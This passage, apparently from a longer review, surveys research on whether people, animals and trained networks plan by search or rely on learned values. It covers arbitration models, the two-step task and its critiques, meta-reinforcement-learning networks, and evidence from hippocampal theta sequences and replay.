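where I₁ and I₂ are the two strengths. If they are 0.8 and 0.3, U is 0.5. If they are 0.8 and 0.7, U is 0.9. With a threshold of 0.7, the person deliberates only in the second case, and stops when deliberation has changed the strengths enough to bring U below 0.7 again.

De Neys accepts that the experiments cannot settle the matter, because nobody knows how little time deliberation needs, and people may have deliberated before giving their first answer. Evans and Stanovich's theory can explain part of the evidence, since it counts rules practised until they are automatic as Type 1. The feeling that an answer is right also gives their theory a signal for when to deliberate, although that signal is often unreliable.

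If De Neys is right, many answers that seem to require reasoning come from reasoning people did years ago, for instance when they learned fractions at school. Similarly, an AI system can do the work during training and later produce the answer directly, which AI researchers call amortized computation. Comparing the strengths of two such answers is not explicit search, because the person does not predict any outcomes.

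### Rules for deciding when to search

Researchers who study model-free and model-based control have proposed more exact rules for arbitration, the process that determines which kind of control governs a choice. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) describe a model in which tree search and stored values each give an estimate of an action's value, along with a variance that measures how uncertain the estimate is. They suggest that, for each action, the brain uses the estimate with the smaller variance.

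Search is more reliable early in training, because a single observation immediately affects every value that depends on it, while stored values pass the information back one step at a time. But each step of search adds some error, since a planner with limited time has to skip branches. After long practice, stored values can therefore become more reliable, especially for actions several steps away from the reward.

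This would explain why extensively trained rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. It also explains some exceptions. Rats that had learned two different actions for two different foods still adjusted when they no longer wanted one of the foods, even after extensive training, because, in the model, spreading experience over more actions slows the improvement of stored values. Rats also kept adjusting how often they went to the food tray, which was only one step from the food, although the evidence for this is weaker. The model is less successful with people, since experiments have repeatedly failed to show that extensive training makes them stop adjusting. The basic model also saves no effort, because the brain has to search before it can compare the two variances.

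Kool and colleagues propose that people weigh the benefit of model-based control against the mental effort it takes. Suppose planning raises the chance of a correct choice from 60% to 80%. If a correct choice earns 1 point, planning is worth 0.2 points on average, and if it earns 5 points, planning is worth 1. Someone who would give up 0.5 points to avoid the effort should plan only for the larger reward. If planning doesn't improve accuracy, the size of the reward should make no difference. As predicted, people in the two experiments in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* used more model-based control for larger rewards, but only when it was likely to earn them more than model-free control. The experiments varied the benefit of planning but not the effort it required, so they support only the part of the proposal about benefits.

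Both rules treat the two kinds of control as separate sources of advice. Most models add the two recommendations together with fixed weights. Lei and Solway (2022), in *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, tested this with data from about 550 people. The more the two systems disagreed about how much better one option was than the other, the less influence model-based control had, although people also became more cautious. Lei and Solway had expected model-based control to become stronger when the systems recommended different actions and disagreed strongly about the options' values. The result fits poorly with the idea that conflict prompts people to plan. However, they could not rule out that people were responding to how close the options were in value within each system, which was closely related to the disagreement between systems.

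People can also shift quickly between habitual and goal-directed control. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, people practised a sequence of actions and then had only 0.6 seconds to respond. Modelling suggested that at least half of them adjusted how much the practised habit influenced their responses, depending on whether it served their current goal.

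### Search that ends in stored values

People may not have to choose between search and stored values at all. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, propose that people search a few steps ahead and use stored values for everything beyond, a method they call plan-until-habit. If k is the number of steps a person looks ahead, the value of an action is

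Qₖ(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × ( R(s, a, s′) + γ max Qₖ₋₁(s′, a′) )

where Q₀ is the stored value and γ is the discount factor. This is the model-based equation, cut off after k steps. If k is 0, the person relies on stored values alone. If k is large enough to reach the end of the tree, the person does not use them.

In the earlier example, the model-free traveller had stored values of 5 for the market and 1 for the harbour before the reward of 5 moved to the harbour's left turn. Suppose γ is 1, and the traveller now knows where each road leads and has heard about the change.

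| Steps of search | Value of the market | Value of the harbour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | Market |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | Market |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | Harbour |

Searching one step ahead makes no difference, because the traveller looks only as far as the market and then uses the old value of turning left there. Searching two steps ahead reveals the change. One step would have been enough if the traveller had instead heard that the two roads had swapped destinations.

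Looking two steps ahead gains 5 in this case, but the traveller cannot know that before searching. In *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019) work out how a planner could estimate the value of another step of search in advance. The step is worth taking if it is expected to improve the choice by more than the reward the planner could have earned in the same time.

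For example, suppose that a traveller is sure the market is worth 5 and estimates that the harbour is worth 4. One more step of search would change the harbour's estimate to either 7 or 1, with equal probability. Without that step, the traveller goes to the market and expects 5. With it, the traveller goes to the harbour for 7 half the time and to the market for 5 otherwise, an average of 6, so the step is worth 1. If the step takes two seconds and the traveller usually earns 0.3 per second, the traveller gives up 0.6 to search, so the step is worth taking. If a further step could change the harbour's estimate by no more than 1, it would not affect the decision, so the traveller stops. A traveller who usually earns 0.6 per second would not take even the first step, because it would mean giving up 1.2.

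Sezener and colleagues use bell-shaped distributions instead of two possible results, but the reasoning is the same. In their model, search reduces uncertainty because it pushes the stored value further into the future, where discounting shrinks it. If stored values have a standard deviation of σ and the discount factor is γ, the uncertainty after k steps is γᵏσ. With a σ of 5 and a γ of 0.8, it falls to 4 after one step and 3.2 after two. As practice makes stored values more accurate, less uncertainty remains, so the planner searches less. Sezener and colleagues argue that deciding whether to search takes little computation because the planner can reuse most of its earlier calculations.

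Keramati and colleagues tested plan-until-habit with a game that had three stages. People made two choices in a row, each of which led to its usual destination 70% of the time and to a less common one otherwise. One of four final states contained a reward, which stayed there for about five rounds before moving. After a win, the different depths of search recommend different first choices:

| How the person reached the reward | No search | One step | Two steps |
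|---|---|---|---|
| Usual result, then usual result | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual result, then rare result | Repeat | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare result, then usual result | Repeat | Switch | Switch |
| Rare result, then rare result | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

A person who looks one step ahead tries to return to the middle state that came before the reward. A person who looks two steps ahead aims for the final state and considers which first choice is more likely to lead there.

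Fifteen people had two seconds for each choice, and another 15 had 0.7 seconds. In both groups, a mixture of one-step and two-step search best explained the first choices, with no need to assume that some were based on stored values alone. The group with less time relied more on one-step search. People who stopped after one step without using stored values would have had no preference between the first two options, since neither brought an immediate reward. The results therefore support a combination of search and stored values, although the groups were small and one of the expected differences did not appear after unrewarded rounds. They also don't show that people chose how deeply to search, because the shorter time limit may just have interrupted them.

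*Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2013) treats a habit as a stored sequence of actions that the planner can choose as a whole. Habits therefore supply some of the candidates for search, rather than the values at the end of it.

### A network with a simple default and a flexible controller

These rules assume that the brain has two ways of choosing and explain how it might combine them. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain why there are two. It suggests that a learner adapts better to new tasks if it keeps the description of its own behaviour short.

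The minimum description length principle says that the best model of some data is the one that gives the smallest value of

L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data once the model is known. Suppose somebody went to the market on 95 of the past 100 days and to the harbour on the other five. "The market, except on these five days" is much shorter than a list of 100 destinations. A more complicated rule that also explained the exceptions would be better only if it added less length than listing them.

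Moskovitz and colleagues apply this principle to an agent with two policies. Training maximises

expected reward − λ × [ L(π₀) + L(π | π₀) ]

Here π₀ is a default policy, π is a control policy that determines what the agent does, and λ sets how much description length matters. Two recurrent networks with the same design and input produce the policies. Noise in the default network penalises complexity, so it tends to learn simple rules. The control network has no such restriction, but training penalises it for departing from the default. The penalty is the number of extra bits needed to describe its behaviour to somebody who expects the default. If the default policy chooses the market 90% of the time, the penalty is log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, for a control policy that always chooses the market, and log₂(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits, for one that always chooses the harbour.

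In one simulation, a cue told the agent which of two places to reach, and one place came up more often. The trained agent could reach both. When the researchers removed the control network, the agent always went to the more common destination. The default network had received the cue throughout training but had learned to ignore it. People with damage to the prefrontal cortex make a similar mistake when they set out for a new place and end up somewhere familiar.

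The agent also behaved like people in the Stroop task, which shows colour words in various colours, such as "red" in blue letters. People take longer to name the colour when it conflicts with the word, because they are more used to reading words than naming colours. The agent's default network learned to read the word and ignore the colour, so the control network needed more processing cycles to give the right answer when word and colour conflicted. Like people, the agent preferred blocks of trials with fewer conflicts. In a related experiment, people learned to call shapes by colour names, which was difficult at first. After long practice, this became more automatic than naming the shapes' actual colours, and the same reversal occurred in the agent.

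In another simulation, the agent chose between options with several features. It decided by one feature and ignored the rest, a shortcut that people also use. When the researchers reduced the penalty for departing from the default, the agent considered more of the features, but its default network still favoured the shortcut. This fits evidence that a tempting first answer can remain active in people who go on to give a better one.

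The results were less clear on a task of two successive choices, which researchers use to distinguish model-based from model-free control. With carefully chosen settings, the control network's behaviour looked model-based and the default network's model-free. With most other settings, the patterns were mixed, and either kind of behaviour could appear in either network. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that people and animals also show mixed patterns. But because the model can produce so many patterns, matching one of them is only weak evidence for it.

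Most of these comparisons concern the direction of an effect rather than its size. The similarities are more impressive because the researchers trained the agent to do the tasks rather than to imitate people, but they did not test how accurately it predicts individual choices. After longer training, the agent was also slower to abandon an action that no longer affected its reward. Animals show this effect, but it has been difficult to produce in experiments with people.

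The study also gives only limited evidence that training can create two systems, because Moskovitz and colleagues built the two networks themselves and made simplicity a goal for only one. Training did determine what each network learned. Researchers in earlier work of this kind had to withhold information from the default network to make it different, whereas here it learned which information to ignore. A learner that faces many related tasks and a penalty on complexity may therefore come to handle common cases with a simple rule and exceptions with a more flexible one. Whether an undivided network would do the same depends partly on whether ordinary training favours compact programs.

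The flexible part may not search, either. The control network changed its route when the cue changed, as the fourth test requires, but it had practised with both destinations and could have learned a separate route to each. In another navigation task, the agent took several attempts to find the shortest path to a new goal, though fewer than a network trained without the penalty. A planner that knew the layout and the location of the goal could have worked out the path before moving. Moskovitz and colleagues cite other work of theirs in which recurrent networks learned model-based computations under similar conditions. Such a network could still compute all its values in parallel. The simulations did not test whether the controller represents several candidate routes and scores them.

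## Whether choices alone can reveal search

Much of the evidence that people mix model-based and model-free control comes from one experiment, the two-step task. Researchers use it to estimate how far a person's choices depend on knowledge of what leads to what. The estimate comes entirely from these choices, so disputes about the task are also disputes about how much behaviour can reveal about planning.

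### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) had 17 people play about 200 rounds of a game for money. In each round, the player first picked one of two symbols. One symbol led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, while the other did the reverse. Each screen offered two more symbols, and each of these four had its own chance of paying out. These chances drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so players had to keep learning, but the 70/30 split never changed.

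Rounds with a rare transition are the most informative. Suppose all the symbols have a value of 0.5, and a player picks the left symbol. It unexpectedly leads to the blue screen, where the player picks another symbol and wins. With a learning rate of 0.4, that symbol's value rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

A simple model-free learner credits its first choice with the win as well, so the left symbol also rises to 0.7. The right symbol stays at 0.5, and the learner will probably pick left again. A model-based learner instead works out where each symbol is likely to lead:

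left = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

right = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

It will probably switch to the right symbol, which is more likely to lead back to the blue symbol that just produced a win. The two learners also differ after a rare transition without a win.

| Last round | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Tends to repeat its first choice | Tends to repeat |
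| Rare transition, win | Tends to repeat | Tends to switch |
| Common transition, no win | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, no win | Tends to switch | Tends to repeat |

People showed both patterns. They were more likely to repeat their first choice after a win, but the size of this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. Fourteen of the 17 showed the effect of winning, ten showed the effect of the transition, and seven of those ten showed both. Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that mixes the two sets of values:

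value = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value

The median w was 0.39. In the example, this gives the left symbol a value of 0.65 and the right symbol 0.55, so a typical player would still favor the left symbol, though less strongly than a purely model-free learner would.

Even a w of 1 would not show that a person searches. Daw's parallel network could do the same arithmetic without examining the symbols one at a time. A player could also do the arithmetic as soon as the win appears, leaving nothing to work out when the next round starts. *Gaze data reveal distinct choice processes underlying model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* reports eye movements from 43 people who played the game. Those whose choices looked model-based seemed to have decided before the symbols appeared. They may have compared the options between rounds, but their choices don't reveal whether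 they did.

### Model-free strategies that look model-based

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated learners whose methods they knew and checked whether the usual analysis identified those methods correctly. They used the original task and a simpler one suited to animals. In the simpler task, each second screen has only one option. One screen gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities occasionally swap. Common transitions occur 80% of the time.

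In this version, an ordinary model-free learner produced the model-based pattern. A learner that has found the better first option usually reaches the good screen and wins. When a rare transition takes it to the bad screen, it usually wins nothing. Common wins and rare losses therefore tend to happen when the learner already strongly prefers the option it picked, and it repeats its choice because of that preference. Researchers who look only at the last round will wrongly attribute the repetition to knowledge of the transitions. Akam and colleagues confirmed that researchers can correct this error by accounting for whether the player had picked the better option.

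The correction doesn't help with a learner that treats the last round as a cue. This learner stores separate values for its first choices in four situations: after a win or no win on the pink screen, and after a win or no win on the blue screen. A screen that has just produced a win is likely to produce another, so the learner finds by trial and error that it should go left after a pink win and right after a blue one. In the rare-transition example, it switches to the right-hand symbol as a planner would, although it has no record that this symbol leads to the blue screen. Another simulated learner kept a running estimate of which screen was better and had a fixed response to each estimate. Its choices also looked model-based.

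Both learners score their options but predict no outcomes, so they fail the second test for search. They also earned more than the ordinary model-free learner, which gives an animal with thousands of rounds of practice a reason to adopt such a strategy. People usually play far fewer rounds, and experimenters explain the transitions to them beforehand. Akam and colleagues accept that there is strong evidence that people use this explanation. The criticism is therefore more serious for animals and for artificial networks trained at length on the task.

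### Planners that look model-free

A planner can also be mistaken for a partly model-free learner. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), Feher da Silva and Hare argued that people who seem partly model-free may be planning with a wrong idea of how the game works. Their earlier simulations, in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), show how this could happen. One type of simulated player believed that a certain first symbol was unlucky and would halve the value of whatever came next. Another learned much faster after common transitions than after rare ones. Both based every first choice on a model of the task, but the standard analysis classified them as mixtures of model-based and model-free learning.

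The researchers also replaced the abstract instructions with a story about magic carpets or spaceships that explained the rare transitions. The odds of winning and the transition probabilities stayed the same. The median w was 0.76 with the carpets and 0.79 with the spaceships, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 among 206 people who had played a later version with abstract instructions.

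Better instructions don't always have such a large effect. When other researchers repeated the magic-carpet experiment with 59 people, they again found a mixture, even after excluding everyone who answered questions about the rules incorrectly. So misunderstanding probably explains some, but not all, of the apparent model-free control. The value of w also seems to depend heavily on how the experimenter describes the game, which makes it a poor measure of any fixed balance between two systems in the brain.

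Habits stored as action sequences can produce the same confusion. Suppose a player decides in advance to press left twice, whatever appears in between. A rare transition takes them to the blue screen, and they win. If they remember only that "left, left" won, they will repeat it and look model-free, although they chose the sequence by predicting its result. Morris and Cushman point out that this confusion arises only because every win looks the same. Their own experiments therefore used rewards from −5 to 5, which a player would more naturally connect with the particular place that produced them. These experiments found signs of both stored sequences and model-free control.

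### A game in which planning hardly pays

People may also know how the game works and see no reason to use that knowledge. Suppose the best pink symbol wins 60% of the time and the best blue one 50%. A player who starts with the left symbol and then picks the better option on either screen will win 57% of the time, and one who starts with the right symbol will win 53%. Planning the first choice takes effort and gains only four percentage points, and only if the player knows which screen is better as the odds drift.

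In their simulations of the original task, Akam and colleagues found that the best model-free learner won 55.8% of rounds and the best model-based learner 55.7%. Kool and colleagues varied w (the weight given to planning), the learning rate and the randomness of choice over a wide range, and found almost no combination in which more planning brought more reward. The same was largely true of two popular variants of the task. Kool and colleagues then designed a version in which each first choice always leads to the same place and payoffs vary more widely. Planning brought more reward in this version, and people did more of it without being told to. A low w in the original task may therefore partly reflect a sensible decision not to plan.

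This makes it difficult to interpret a negative result from Holton and colleagues, whose patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex had played four-in-a-row badly. In a two-step task, 30 patients with such damage did as well as 19 patients with damage elsewhere and 20 healthy people. But none of the groups, including the healthy one, showed significant model-based control, so the task could hardly have detected its loss or shown that the region is unnecessary for simple planning. The participants were mostly in their fifties and sixties, and older people tend to show less model-based control in this task.

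They had nevertheless learned the transitions. All three groups took longer over their second choice after a rare transition, which suggests that the screen they reached surprised them. *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2020) found similar evidence in people's mouse movements. A player can therefore have a model of the task without using it to choose, and an analysis of choices alone will not detect that model.

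### Choices that fit neither learner

The standard analysis describes everyone as a mixture of two learners, even people who behave like neither. Kastner, Yokota and colleagues (2026), in *The choice-wide behavioral association study*, avoided this assumption. In a large set of two-step data from people who had also answered psychiatric questionnaires, they counted how often each person made each possible sequence of up to four choices. They then checked which sequences were more or less common in people who reported more compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts. They found a reliable relation for 31 of the 408 sequences.

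Earlier researchers had fitted the standard model to these data and concluded that more compulsive people plan less. The sequences of choices suggested another explanation, because more compulsive people more often switched to the other first symbol after a common transition led to a win. Both learners would tend to repeat their choice in that situation, so the switch isn't evidence for either one.

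Kastner and colleagues then simulated players who differed only in how often they made this unusual switch. When they fitted the standard model to 50 sets of simulated data, they found a significant relation between compulsiveness and model-based control in 86% of them, although they had not varied planning. A lower estimate of planning can therefore result from behaviour that has nothing to do with planning, though this doesn't prove that compulsive people plan as much as others. The problem affects current research, since psychologists still use versions of the task to measure model-based control, as in *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* (2026).

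### A network that learned the model-based pattern

Researchers can't be certain how a person learned to choose, but they know how they trained an artificial network. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network on a long series of related problems. At each step, the network received what was on the screen, its last action and its last reward, then produced an action and an estimate of future reward. A model-free algorithm adjusted the network's weights according to prediction errors.

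In one set of problems, the network chose repeatedly between two options whose chances of reward changed from one problem to the next. After training, Wang and colleagues froze the weights and gave the network new problems. It still learned, trying both options at first and gradually settling on the better one. The training algorithm could not have produced this learning, because the weights were no longer changing. The network's activity kept track of recent choices and rewards, and training had shaped this activity into a second learning procedure.

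The network's learned procedure differed from the training algorithm that produced it. When Wang and colleagues made the odds change quickly in some periods and slowly in others, the network gave more weight to recent results in the fast periods, as people do. Its learning rate within a problem was also orders of magnitude higher than the training algorithm's rate of 0.00005.

Wang and colleagues also trained a network on the two-step task and froze its weights. The network then produced the model-based pattern, tending to switch to the other first choice after a rare transition and a win. Nobody had given it a table of transitions or a planning algorithm. They propose that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex in much the same way. If so, slow model-free learning could produce some of the flexible behaviour that researchers attribute to a separate planning system.

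This result has two opposite implications for whether trained systems search. The first is that a model-free training method need not produce a model-free agent. Someone who knows only that engineers trained a network by rewarding good actions can't conclude that it relies on fixed values and will adapt slowly. Training can produce a system that responds sensibly to the structure of its surroundings, and the result doesn't rule out that it does so by searching.

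But the result also makes the model-based pattern weaker evidence for search, because the network could have learned one of the shortcuts that Akam and colleagues describe. It had the information needed to learn a rule such as "after a win on blue, go right". In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Li (2022) trained recurrent networks on the task and examined their activity and choices. The activity clustered by which screen the network had reached and whether it had won. Two kinds of model fitted the choices well. One was model-based learning, and the other kept a running estimate of which screen was better and responded to it in a fixed way. Only the second matched the networks' round-by-round probabilities of choosing each option, and further training brought the networks closer to it.

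Li's networks had therefore learned something more useful than a stored value for each symbol, but they had not learned to predict where each choice would lead. In AI terms, training had amortized the planning. This is easy in the two-step task because a few rules cover every situation a player can meet. Larger problems are harder to cover with such rules, so the networks' behaviour here is weak evidence of what training would produce in a game like chess.

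### Measures that discriminate better

As in four-in-a-row, response times can help distinguish search from a fixed rule, because search should take longer when there is more to examine. Lei and Solway used an evidence-accumulation model to analyse choices and response times together. A choice can be slow because a weak preference makes evidence build up slowly or because caution raises the threshold, and analysing both kinds of data let them separate these reasons better than choices alone would.

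People may respond slowly because a choice is difficult or an event surprises them, and neither reason requires search. Holton's participants slowed down after rare transitions without using the transitions to plan. Response times are more informative when an experimenter varies how much there is to search and keeps the difficulty and surprise the same. They don't help detect search in a network that performs the same amount of computation before every action.

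Another measure is whether a player seeks information. Someone who only repeats choices that were rewarded has no reason to try a symbol just because they are unsure of it. In *Active inference and the two-step task*, Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022) reanalysed four two-step datasets with a model that values an option partly for how much its result would change the player's beliefs. About half the participants showed some sensitivity to this information value. The model fitted better than the standard mixture in the two datasets with more model-based choices, and about equally well in the other two.

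A player who values information in this way has to anticipate what they might learn, which is closer to planning than to repeating a rewarded choice. But Wang's network also explored unfamiliar options with its weights frozen, so training can make exploration part of a policy. Better evidence would come from a player who looks for a fact useful only for a plan they have never tried.

The most useful measure is whether a player can adapt to a new goal without new practice. In the two-step task, an experimenter could announce that wins on the blue screen no longer count, or that the first two symbols have swapped destinations, and record the next choice. A player who follows the rule "after a win on blue, go right" would carry on as before, while one who uses a model would change at once, as many people did after the changes in Momennejad's experiments. The change must be one the player has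 not practised, because a network trained on thousands of swapped destinations could have learned a response to each swap.

Passing this test is good evidence that a system uses knowledge of what leads to what, but not that it compared several plans. For example, after a reward changes, a player using Piray and Daw's default representation would choose the same symbol as a player who searched.

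## Whether brain recordings show options being simulated

A search and a learned rule can produce the same choice, so neuroscientists have also looked for simulated options in the brain. Most of this work concerns the hippocampus, a brain structure that people and other animals need for memory and navigation. In rats, researchers can record from hundreds of hippocampal cells at once and work out, many times a second, which place the cells represent. Sometimes it is a place the rat could go next, but researchers disagree about whether the rat uses this activity to choose.

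### Decoding a place

Many cells in the hippocampus are place cells, which fire mostly when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Researchers first measure how often each cell fires in each place while the rat moves around. They can then use the cells' activity at any moment to calculate how probable each place is. If they treat all places as equally likely beforehand and the cells as independent, the calculation is

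P(place | activity) ∝ P(activity of cell 1 | place) × P(activity of cell 2 | place) × …

Suppose cell A fires on average 20 times a second in the left arm of a maze and twice a second in the right arm, while cell B does the reverse. In a tenth of a second, A fires twice and B doesn't fire. If the cells fire at random around these averages, this pattern is 100 times as likely for the left arm as for the right. The decoded probability of the left arm is therefore 99%, even if the rat is standing somewhere else.

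The calculation assigns places to any activity, even noise. Researchers therefore shuffle the data, for example by swapping the cells' identities, and check that the same patterns rarely appear in the shuffled data.

The decoded place moves away from the rat's actual position in two main situations. While a rat runs, its hippocampus follows a rhythm of about eight cycles a second, called theta. Within each cycle, the decoded place tends to move from the rat's position to somewhere ahead. When the rat pauses, short bursts of activity called sharp-wave ripples often contain replay, a brief sequence that represents places other than where the rat is.

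### Both paths at a fork

Johnson and Redish reported in 2007 that when rats reached a decision point in a maze, the location decoded from their brain cells moved ahead of them, first down one path and then down the other. It moved ahead more than behind, so the cells seemed to represent where the rat could go rather than where it had been. *Arbitrating between planning and habit in naturalistic environments* (Mugan and MacIver, 2019) reproduces an example in which these sweeps take less than half a second while the rat pauses.

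Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found a faster alternation in rats running towards a fork. In some stretches, the cells represented the left arm in one theta cycle, the right arm in the next, then the left again. Each cycle lasts about 125 milliseconds, in which a rat at typical speed covers about six centimetres. The researchers found 141 stretches with switches across at least four cycles in a row, and shuffling the order of the cycles rarely produced as much alternation (p = 0.0034). The alternation did not require the rats to stop or look from side to side.

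This is the best evidence from rats that the brain represents several candidates. The decoded activity did not reliably predict which arm the rat would take, but a planner that compares two arms has to represent both, whichever it chooses. A more serious problem is that the rat may already have decided. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2021) reports that the coming choice could be decoded from slower patterns of activity in both regions while rats were still on the path before the fork.

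The alternation may also have little to do with choosing. Kay and colleagues found that the cells also switched between the rat's current heading and another direction, even while it ran. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* (2022) suggests that such patterns come from a general process for representing possibilities. But what the cells represent depends on learning. *Skipping ahead* (2021) reports that the sequences within theta cycles are absent the first time a rat crosses an environment.

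### Replay of the route ahead

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded from four rats in an arena two metres square with 36 wells. The rats alternated between finding chocolate at an unpredictable well and returning to a home well that changed each day. While the rats paused, their place cells produced sequences that lasted about a tenth of a second and traced paths between 40 centimetres and two metres long. Sequences that began away from the home well ended at it more often than at any other well, and they matched the path the rat was about to take better than the path it had just taken.

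Two further results make it less likely that the rats were just remembering earlier trips. For the first 19 trials each day, every trip home began at a different well, and the sequences still matched the path the rat was about to take. They also matched when the rat went somewhere other than home. However, this match doesn't show that the rat compared that path with others. The sequence could be a plan the rat had already made by some other method, such as the settling process of the spacetime attractor.

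Widloski and Foster (2022), in *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, tested whether replay reflects knowledge of what leads to what. They placed transparent barriers in six of 12 possible positions, which allows 924 arrangements, and used a new arrangement in each session with barriers. Replays mostly went around the barriers. To check that this was not chance, the researchers measured how well each session's replays fitted the actual arrangement and the 923 others. In 27 of 31 sessions, the actual arrangement fitted better than 95% of the others.

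The replays adapted quickly within each session, although the rats had already learned many conflicting arrangements. Most place cells kept firing in the same places, so the routes between places changed much more than the representation of the places. We would expect this if rats have a map and update its connections, and it is good evidence for the second test, prediction from a model. It doesn't show what the predictions are for. Diekmann and Cheng (2023) describe the same result as consistent with the idea that replay helps animals learn.

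*Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (2026) reports that replay sequences in the three seconds before animals set off differed depending on where the animals were about to go. But Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025), in *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay*, found that replay tends not to repeat itself and, just after a rat stops, tends not to follow the path the rat has just taken. Such replay will sometimes follow the rat's future path without any planning. This could explain part of the match with future behaviour, though not why so many sequences ended at the home well.

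### Replay that does not predict the choice

Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice*, reached the opposite conclusion from Pfeiffer and Foster. Their four rats had to find which of eight maze arms contained a large reward and keep returning to it. After four to 15 rewards, the reward moved to another arm without a signal. Before each choice, the rat had to wait at a central port for up to 20 seconds, which gave it plenty of time to plan.

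The rats most consistently replayed the arm that had been the goal before the current one. While they were searching for the new goal, the previous goal made up about 20% of their replays of distant places before a choice, compared with the 12.5% expected if they replayed all eight arms equally. Their replays also favoured arms they had not visited recently. Replay of the arm they were about to choose increased only slightly, and not in every rat. It occurred less than once per trial on average.

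Gillespie and colleagues also checked whether replay affected individual choices. If rats needed to replay the correct arm to choose it, they should have replayed it less before mistakes. Two rats showed no difference, and the other two replayed the arm they were about to enter more often before mistakes than before correct choices. Replay of the old goal did not change how likely the rats were to visit it. A statistical model that used the number of replays to distinguish correct trials from mistakes did little better than guessing.

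They suggest that earlier results reflect reward history. In their own experiment, replay of the current goal became consistently more common only after the rat had collected at least five rewards there, and Pfeiffer and Foster's home well also repeatedly gave rewards. This could explain why replay favoured the home well, but it doesn't explain why the sequences matched the rat's path when it went elsewhere.

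The experiments may also have tested different parts of planning. A rat that remembers which of the eight arms has the reward doesn't have to work out a route, because only one leads there. In an arena, especially one with moving barriers, the rat must find a route as well as remember the destination. Replay might help the rat find a route without determining the destination.

The researchers also selected different events. Widloski and Foster classed only about 6% of their candidate events as replay, whereas Gillespie and colleagues could read a continuous sequence of places in about 95% of ripples. A relation that holds only for certain replays could be missed in the larger set. Gillespie and colleagues checked for this by separately analysing replays that ran outwards from the centre and the last replay before each choice, but their result did not change.

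### Replay as training

Replay that doesn't affect the next choice may still affect later ones. Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed in 2018 that the brain uses replay to update stored values, much as Q-learning does, but with remembered steps in place of new experience. In their theory, the best step to replay is the one that would increase future reward the most:

usefulness of replaying a step = gain × need

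Gain is how much more reward the update would bring each time the animal returns to that place. Need is how often the animal can expect to return, with later visits counting for less. The successor representation also contains this information about future visits.

Suppose a rat at a junction has a stored value of 5 for turning left and 0 for turning right, so it turns left. If replay revealed that the right turn is worth 8, the rat would change its choice and gain 3 per visit. If it expects the equivalent of two more visits, the replay has a usefulness of 3 × 2 = 6. Replay that only raised the value of the left turn from 5 to 6 would have no gain for a rat that always takes the better option, since it would turn left anyway. A gain of 10 at a junction the rat expects to visit 0.1 times has a usefulness of only 1.

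The theory explains why replay sometimes runs forwards and sometimes backwards. After an unexpected reward, the most useful update is to the step that led to it, then to the step before that, so replay runs back along the path. Before a run, need is greatest for the places ahead, so replay runs forwards. Diba and Buzsáki had found this pattern in rats on a straight track. Of 887 forward sequences, 841 occurred before a run, and 395 of 464 reverse sequences occurred after one.

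The theory also correctly predicts that a larger reward increases reverse replay but has little effect on forward replay. However, it specifies only which replay would be most useful, and Mattar and Daw do not claim to explain how the brain chooses what to replay. To calculate gain exactly, the brain would need to know the result of an update before making it. Gillespie's results are also hard to reconcile with the theory. Rats stopped favouring the old goal within a few trials, but continued to replay it through at least two further changes of goal. Need can explain this only if the rats expected to use the old goal again.

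If Mattar and Daw are right, much replay is training rather than search. A rat that replays its path after finding food changes its stored values, and the next time it reaches the junction it only compares two of them. It then fails every test that concerns prediction at the moment of choice, but it did use a prediction earlier, which makes this amortized computation. Forward replay just before a choice could still be explicit search if the rat replays several paths, updates their values and follows the result. A recording of one sequence may look the same whether the replay is training or search.

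### Fast and slow sequences in people

Researchers can seldom record individual brain cells in people, so most of the evidence comes from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. People look at a set of pictures, and researchers train a program to recognise the pattern of activity that each picture evokes. They then check whether these patterns reappear in a meaningful order when the pictures are absent.

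*Fast Sequences of Non-spatial State Representations in Humans* (2016) reported the first such sequences in people. Participants had learned which states led to which in a non-spatial task. The patterns were 40 milliseconds apart, so a sequence of four states took about 120 milliseconds. The sequences ran backwards, although the connections in the task went only one way, so they can't have simulated a route in the order a person would follow it. They could have helped people work out which earlier states led to a reward.

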